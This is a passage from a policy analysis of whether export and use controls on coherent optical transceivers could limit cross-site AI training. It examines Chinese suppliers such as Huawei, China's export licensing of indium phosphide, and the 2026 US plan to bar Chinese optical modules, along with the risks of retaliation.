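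Chinese firms are also investing in the parts they lack. Accelink planned to raise up to 3.5 billion yuan (about $500 million) from its share sale, mostly for new production lines and research. Lightwave's *Huawei* (2026) describes 2-terabit pluggable modules among Huawei's products, so the company may already have narrowed the gap with Western suppliers in the products where they are strongest.

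The West will probably keep a lead in small, efficient modules for some years. That lead is very valuable to the companies that sell them but much less useful to a government that wants to prevent cross-site training, because chips of a kind first sold around 2020 are good enough for such training.

### A limit on sites inside the United States

Chinese supply would do least to weaken a site cap on American developers. American networks already use almost no Huawei or ZTE equipment, and large cloud companies have strong commercial and legal reasons not to bring it back. A use license would also apply to the operator of a link, whoever made the equipment.

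A sales license might not cover Chinese-made pluggable modules, since Chinese companies can still sell optical transceivers to American data centers. If such a module contains a Marvell DSP, the United States could control it by attaching conditions to the chip. That would not work for a module with a Chinese DSP, so the license would have to cover imports as well as sales by American makers. A developer could also move part of its training to another country, where it might have a choice of suppliers.

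### American denial aimed at China

Chinese supply weakens this use of the control point more than any other. Huawei can sell complete systems to Chinese developers, and the backbone it describes shows that it can deliver them on a national scale. A very large project might face delays if Huawei can't make enough 800-gigabit transceivers, but there are no public figures on how many it could make in a year. If the project used 400-gigabit equipment instead, the extra cost would be small compared with the cost of the AI chips.

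A ban on parts would hurt other Chinese companies more than Huawei. Module makers that use Marvell's DSPs would be unable to make their coherent products until they found a replacement, and ZTE and FiberHome might be too. Huawei, the Chinese supplier over which the United States has the least influence, would gain their customers and perhaps a new business selling DSPs to its former rivals.

A Chinese developer also needs long links less than an American developer under a site cap does, because it could put its chips on one large campus unless China adopted its own cap. An American export control on coherent equipment could therefore slow some Chinese projects or make them more expensive, but it would be unlikely to stop any.

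### Countries that can buy from either side

Outside the United States and China, the strength of this control point depends on the buyer. Huawei is a serious competitor in many of these markets. IEEE ComSoc lists it with Ciena, Nokia, Infinera and Fujitsu as the leading optical vendors, excluding sales into China, though the list seems to predate Nokia's purchase of Infinera. TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* says that network operators' executives rate Huawei's technology very highly and usually want it as a supplier where the law allows.

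Huawei is now marketing to the telecom companies that would build links for AI. EconoTimes' *Huawei Pitches Optical Network Services for AI Data Center Growth* (2026) reports that, at a forum in Vienna in October 2026, Huawei proposed that these companies sell connections to large cloud companies and private lines for computing, using equipment that carries between 800 gigabits and 2 terabits per second. ZTE's trial in Istanbul gives buyers in the region another option.

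The shortage of Western equipment makes these offers more attractive. Huawei and ZTE may be able to deliver sooner, because their home market has shrunk, which could have left them with spare capacity. If Washington blocked a sale by Ciena to a data center operator in the Persian Gulf or Southeast Asia, the operator might get its links from China earlier than Ciena would have supplied them.

The United States has a better way to influence such an operator if its site runs on American AI chips. As a condition of the chip license, it could require the operator to declare its links or to avoid Huawei equipment between sites. The operator would then risk losing its chips, which are much harder to replace than transceivers. The United States does not have this option if the site uses Chinese AI chips as well as Chinese optics.

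Western equipment could also reach Chinese developers through third countries. A trading company there could buy pluggable modules legally and resell them to a developer that an American rule was meant to exclude. The original seller would find it hard to trace the modules.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China agreed to limit cross-site training, Beijing would control Chinese production, so it would no longer be a source of supply outside the agreement. China has few large makers of coherent systems, and the state has direct authority over some of the industry. According to Accelink's prospectus, the central government wholly owns China Information and Communication Technologies Group, which controls Accelink and is also FiberHome's parent. Huawei and ZTE need the government's goodwill for much of their business.

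The two governments would also need Finland and Japan to apply the same rules to Nokia and NTT. If all four countries did so, developers anywhere would struggle to find a new supplier of high-capacity coherent equipment. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which controls on the makers could cover nearly the whole world.

Each government would have trouble trusting the other's records, because the other would control its own makers, might want its own developers to cheat, and could order a factory to leave some modules out. A link of thousands of transceivers would be hard to hide for long, since it needs amplifier sites, fiber and power that inspectors could look for. The few hundred modules that low-communication training needs would be easy to hide, and a developer using China's existing backbone would not need new ones at all. An agreement based on the makers' records could limit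 the fastest links between large sites, but both sides would have to check what the chips were doing to rule out training over slower links.

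## Retaliation, materials and the 2026 dispute over Chinese optical modules

A government that restricted coherent equipment would cost its own makers some sales, as Acacia and Oclaro found when they lost ZTE as a customer. China might also retaliate by withholding materials that optical manufacturers elsewhere need. Since February 2025, it has required licenses for exports of indium phosphide, the semiconductor used to make most high-speed communication lasers. In 2026, American officials planned a ban on new Chinese optical modules, and the dispute that followed showed what companies on both sides could lose.

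### Why coherent transceivers need indium phosphide

Long-distance links use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometers, because glass fiber absorbs very little of it and the usual amplifiers work in that range. Indium phosphide and the materials grown on it emit light efficiently at this wavelength, while silicon does not. To make lasers, manufacturers grow thin layers of semiconductor on a polished disc of indium phosphide, called a wafer or substrate, then etch the lasers into the layers and cut the disc into chips.

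In most pluggable coherent modules, one laser supplies both the beam that carries outgoing data and the steady light that the receiver mixes with the incoming beam. Many makers, though not Acacia or ZTE, use indium phosphide for the modulator as well as the laser.

Three companies make about 90% of the world's indium phosphide wafers. Japan's Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT together account for almost 80%, and Japan's JX Advanced Metals for around 10%, according to *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, a June 2026 Reuters story in Mining Weekly. AXT is based in California but makes most of these wafers in China through a subsidiary, Beijing Tongmei, so it needs Chinese permits to export them. China also produced 70% of the world's indium in 2024.

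### How China's export licensing has worked

China requires a permit to export indium phosphide rather than banning exports, and Chinese officials control how long a permit takes. AXT's subsidiary received its first permits in late June 2025, more than four months after the rule began. Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* reports that the company's indium phosphide revenue was only $3.6 million that quarter. A year later it was $30.7 million, and Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports $54.3 million for the third quarter of 2026.

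Those figures overstate how freely exports recovered, because they include sales within China, which need no permit. More than half of AXT's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China. In May 2026, AXT still called export permits its most significant challenge, and two Taiwanese makers of optical products had faced shortages because of the delays. The average price of a 6-inch wafer had risen by 250% since the controls began, to $5,000.

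The American laser maker Coherent, which buys mainly from AXT, warned investors of a shortage in early May. About a week later, its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation on President Trump's trip to China, partly to raise the permit delays. Trade negotiators from the two countries had also discussed the problem in Seoul before the leaders' summit on May 14 and 15. China began approving a new batch of exports in late May, according to Han (2026), in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*, although people in the industry expected only limited relief. The timing suggests that the appeal helped. If so, Beijing can speed up or slow down permits to suit its diplomacy.

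By November, limited supply may have been a bigger problem than export permits. 中财网's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026), an item on a Chinese investor site, reports that AXT had largely secured the permits for its fourth-quarter shipments, but that orders generally took more than nine months to fill. AXT was also rationing its customers inside China, so supply would have been short even without export controls. But the controls still favor Chinese laser makers, which can buy from AXT's factories without waiting for a permit.

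Buyers outside China have few quick alternatives. Sumitomo told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production, but it uses much of its own output. A new wafer plant usually takes two to three years to start production, and a laser maker must test a new supplier's wafers extensively before relying on them. Chinese producers such as Yunnan Germanium are expanding quickly, but they too need permits to export.

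Lumentum, another American laser maker, had bought wafers mainly from Sumitomo and JX but has chosen to depend more on wafers from China. Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum* reports that in July 2026 Lumentum reserved part of AXT's output until the end of 2031 and agreed to pay $87 million in deposits. Lumentum apparently expects the permits to continue, or considers a wafer shortage the greater risk.

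Coherent transceivers use only a little of this material. A 6-inch wafer has an area of about 17,700 square millimeters. Suppose that, after waste and defects, each wafer yielded lasers and modulators for only 200 transceivers, which is a pessimistic assumption. The fastest version of Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites would then need

345,000 transceivers ÷ 200 per wafer = 1,725 wafers

1,725 wafers × $5,000 ≈ $8.6 million

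That is about 0.5% of the estimated cost of the transceivers and a sixth of AXT's indium phosphide revenue for a single quarter. Coherent module makers could therefore afford much higher wafer prices, and a modest stockpile would last them through a long interruption in supply. A maker without a stockpile would be more vulnerable because it would have to compete for wafers with the makers of lasers for short-reach modules, which data centers buy by the million.

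### The American plan to bar new Chinese modules

The FCC, the US telecom regulator, must authorize many kinds of electronic equipment before companies can import or sell them. Its Covered List identifies equipment and suppliers it considers a threat to national security. The FCC refuses to authorize new models of listed equipment, but models it has already approved can usually stay on sale.

On July 22, 2026, the FCC adopted rules that extended this system to components. Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* describes a plan to bar the components of listed equipment as well as the finished products. According to 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, a Chinese commentary, the new rules bar imports of equipment that contains listed companies' logic-bearing parts, such as processors. Huawei and ZTE have been on the list since 2021, so a module with a Huawei DSP should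 be barred whatever its brand.

On August 4, Reuters revealed a separate, broader plan by the FCC, which was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers. China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026) summarizes the aim as preventing Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting American data centers. Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year but could still change or abandon it. 凤凰网's *美国被曝拟禁止进口中国新型号光模块* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, adds that officials wanted to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment American networks are still removing at great expense.

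The plan mainly concerned short-reach modules. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025, according to Counterpoint. But Cignal AI expected the plan to have little effect on coherent modules, because the leading makers have them made outside China.

Shares in Innolight, the largest Chinese maker, fell by as much as 16% on August 5 as investors reacted to the threat, The Next Web reported. Innolight earned about 62% of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？*, and its competitor Eoptolink earned more than 94% abroad, nearly all of it from American cloud companies. The Pentagon had added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies in June, which Innolight disputes.

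Analysts argued that American buyers would also suffer. Neil Shah of Counterpoint warned that cloud companies would pay more for modules and get less work out of their expensive AI chips. Cignal AI expected higher prices, longer waits and slower construction. In May, the Foundation for American Innovation had estimated that a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. The foundation considers the dependence on Chinese suppliers dangerous but also found that the American makers Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace them.

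China's embassy in Washington said Beijing would take all necessary measures against any action that seriously harmed its interests, but did not name any. Cignal AI thought China could hold back indium phosphide and small but essential parts such as optical isolators, which stop reflected light from disturbing a laser. Coherent transceivers use both, so retaliation could hurt Ciena and Marvell even though the ban would barely affect their competitors.

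### From September to November

On September 11, the FCC was due to publish the rules it had adopted in July, and Innolight and the other leading Chinese module makers were not on the list of restricted companies. Kwon reported relief in the industry. The rules dealt with equipment authorization and parts from companies already on the Covered List. The import ban reported in August was still under discussion, although some news coverage treated the omission as settling the dispute.

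That month, members of Congress from both parties introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. In October, Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering banning only Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second. *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), a republished Reuters story, cites two people who confirmed that officials were considering this threshold. Makers expect volume production of these modules to begin in 2028 and widespread installation in data centers to follow in 2029, so American suppliers would have about two years to expand.

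According to the same story, Microsoft and several other buyers met White House officials a few weeks after the August report to warn of supply problems. Microsoft had 35 American data centers under construction and another 134 planned. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, said a ban could bring construction close to a halt, because many cloud companies had already bought AI chips that would sit idle without modules to connect them.

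The latest news is from November 18. AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports that the administration intended to go ahead with the curb but could still change its mind. Amazon, Google, Meta, Cisco and the cloud company CoreWeave had joined Microsoft at the White House meeting. The executives said American companies might need up to ten years to comply. According to one person familiar with the lobbying, they also raised the possibility that China would ban exports of indium phosphide.

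Cignal AI had predicted in August that the measure would not last. That may still be right, but three months of opposition from the largest buyers had not stopped the plan. A 3.2-terabit threshold would also not cover the coherent modules now on sale or in development for cross-site links, which run at up to 1.6 terabits, or Innolight's 2.4-terabit "coherent-lite" project with Google.

### Whether a rule follows the company or the factory

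A ban on "Chinese" modules can apply to modules made in China, to modules from Chinese companies, or to both. Cignal AI gives the example of a module with a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics that is made in Malaysia and sold under TeraHop, the brand Innolight uses outside China. A ban would cover this module only if it applied to Chinese companies regardless of where they manufacture. Cignal AI also asks what would happen if Cisco put its own label on a module made by Innolight.

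Whether a rule targets the place of manufacture or particular companies matters because Innolight has been building capacity in Southeast Asia. 华尔街见闻 reports that by 2025 its factories outside China could meet American demand alone. If that is accurate, a rule based only on place of manufacture would mostly move production that Innolight had already prepared to move. Cignal AI considers such rules easy to get around and took the August report to mean a ban on particular companies. 凤凰网's account suggests a mixture of the two, with the FCC barring all new models made in China and exempting many non-Chinese suppliers.

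A company-based rule also has gaps. The Chinese component maker Tianfu has set up a joint venture in Singapore to sell optical products outside China. Tianfu's Singapore subsidiary holds 35% of the venture, so a rule that covered only majority-owned affiliates would miss it. To close this gap, the regulator would have to lower the ownership threshold or investigate who controls each supplier.

The FCC's Covered List has grown from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign-made technology, according to *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026). Li adds that the commission now also looks at who owns a product's design and who wrote its firmware. American companies have resisted this expansion. ITI asked the FCC to focus on suppliers and products with clear links to foreign adversaries, according to 金融界's *FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026). *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions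 on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that in August the commission narrowed restrictions on foreign power inverters that it had introduced only a month earlier.

Regulators would have to make the same choice in writing an export control on coherent equipment. Ciena uses contract manufacturers in several countries, so a control that covered only American-made modules would miss many of its products. A control based on the company rather than the place of manufacture would cover them, but it would miss modules that other firms build with Marvell's or Nokia's DSPs. The best test is probably where the DSP was designed, because a module maker can change its factory, brand or owner much more easily than it can replace the DSP. The United States can already apply such a test to American designs through the foreign direct product rule.

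The exemption for existing models would be a mistake in a control on cross-site training, because the coherent modules already on sale are fast enough for such training. A control on new models alone would leave developers with all the equipment they need. The exemption makes sense for the FCC, which wants to keep out future Chinese products without disrupting existing data centers.

A domestic use license would avoid these problems, because it binds the operator.

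### Where each side can hurt the other

Neither country controls the whole optical supply chain, so each could answer a restriction at one layer with a restriction at another.

| Layer | Who could withhold it | Who would suffer first | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indium phosphide wafers | China, through AXT's factories | Coherent, Lumentum and Taiwanese makers | Sumitomo and JX; new plants after two to three years |
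| Optical isolators and packaging | China | Most Western module makers | Stockpiles |
| Short-reach modules | China could stop exports; the US could bar imports | American cloud companies; Innolight and Eoptolink | Factories in Southeast Asia, if the rule exempts them |
| DSPs | The US, through Marvell and Broadcom | Chinese module makers, and the American sellers | Chinese DSPs, mostly still unproven in pluggables |
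| High-end lasers | The US and Japan | Chinese module makers | China's growing laser industry |

China can also retaliate without announcing it. Its officials already issue the export permits for indium phosphide and could take longer to do so. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Beijing can slow exports of materials or attach conditions to them instead of blocking finished optical products. A foreign government would find it hard to prove that a delay was deliberate, and China could end the delay as soon as the other side made a concession.

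An American export control on coherent equipment would therefore be a bad trade for the United States. If Chinese developers had to use slower domestic equipment, a project the size of Epoch AI's example would cost a little over 1% more. China could retaliate by interrupting supplies that American data centers need in far larger quantities. The companies hurt most might be cloud companies rather than coherent equipment makers, because a cloud company short of short-reach modules would have to leave AI chips idle.

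### The argument that mutual dependence prevents escalation

Some analysts think neither government would let such a conflict go far. Cignal AI compares an exchange of restrictions to "mutually assured destruction". Innolight would lose most of its revenue if China stopped supplying modules, and Marvell and Broadcom would lose some of their largest customers if the United States cut off DSPs. On this view, a government could impose a limited control on coherent equipment without much fear of a severe response, because that would hurt China too.

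Past decisions give this argument some support. The Trump administration left optical modules out of its 2025 tariffs. After a trade truce that October, it also shelved a set of import restrictions, including one on Chinese data center equipment. China required licenses for indium phosphide exports but did not ban them, and it released more after the May summit. A 3.2-terabit threshold would follow the same pattern because it would let the United States act against Chinese suppliers without taking away any module that data centers now use.

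China and the United States both imposed restrictions despite depending on each other's supplies. China introduced its licensing rule even though its module makers rely on American chips. In the year to November 2026, the FCC barred new models of Chinese drones, robots, power inverters and routers, despite China's hold over rare-earth minerals that American industry needs. The threat of mutual damage seems to have made the restrictions narrower and slower.

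It may also weaken over time. Innolight is moving production abroad, Chinese companies are developing their own DSPs, and Coherent is expanding its indium phosphide capacity in Texas. Each reduces what one side would lose in a dispute. Lumentum's agreement with AXT increases that potential loss, but it is a private company's decision about its own supply, and a single refused permit could end it.

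China's response would depend on the purpose of the control. An export ban aimed at Chinese developers would give Beijing an obvious reason to retaliate. A use license for links between American data centers would take almost no sales from Chinese companies, so China would have little reason to retaliate.
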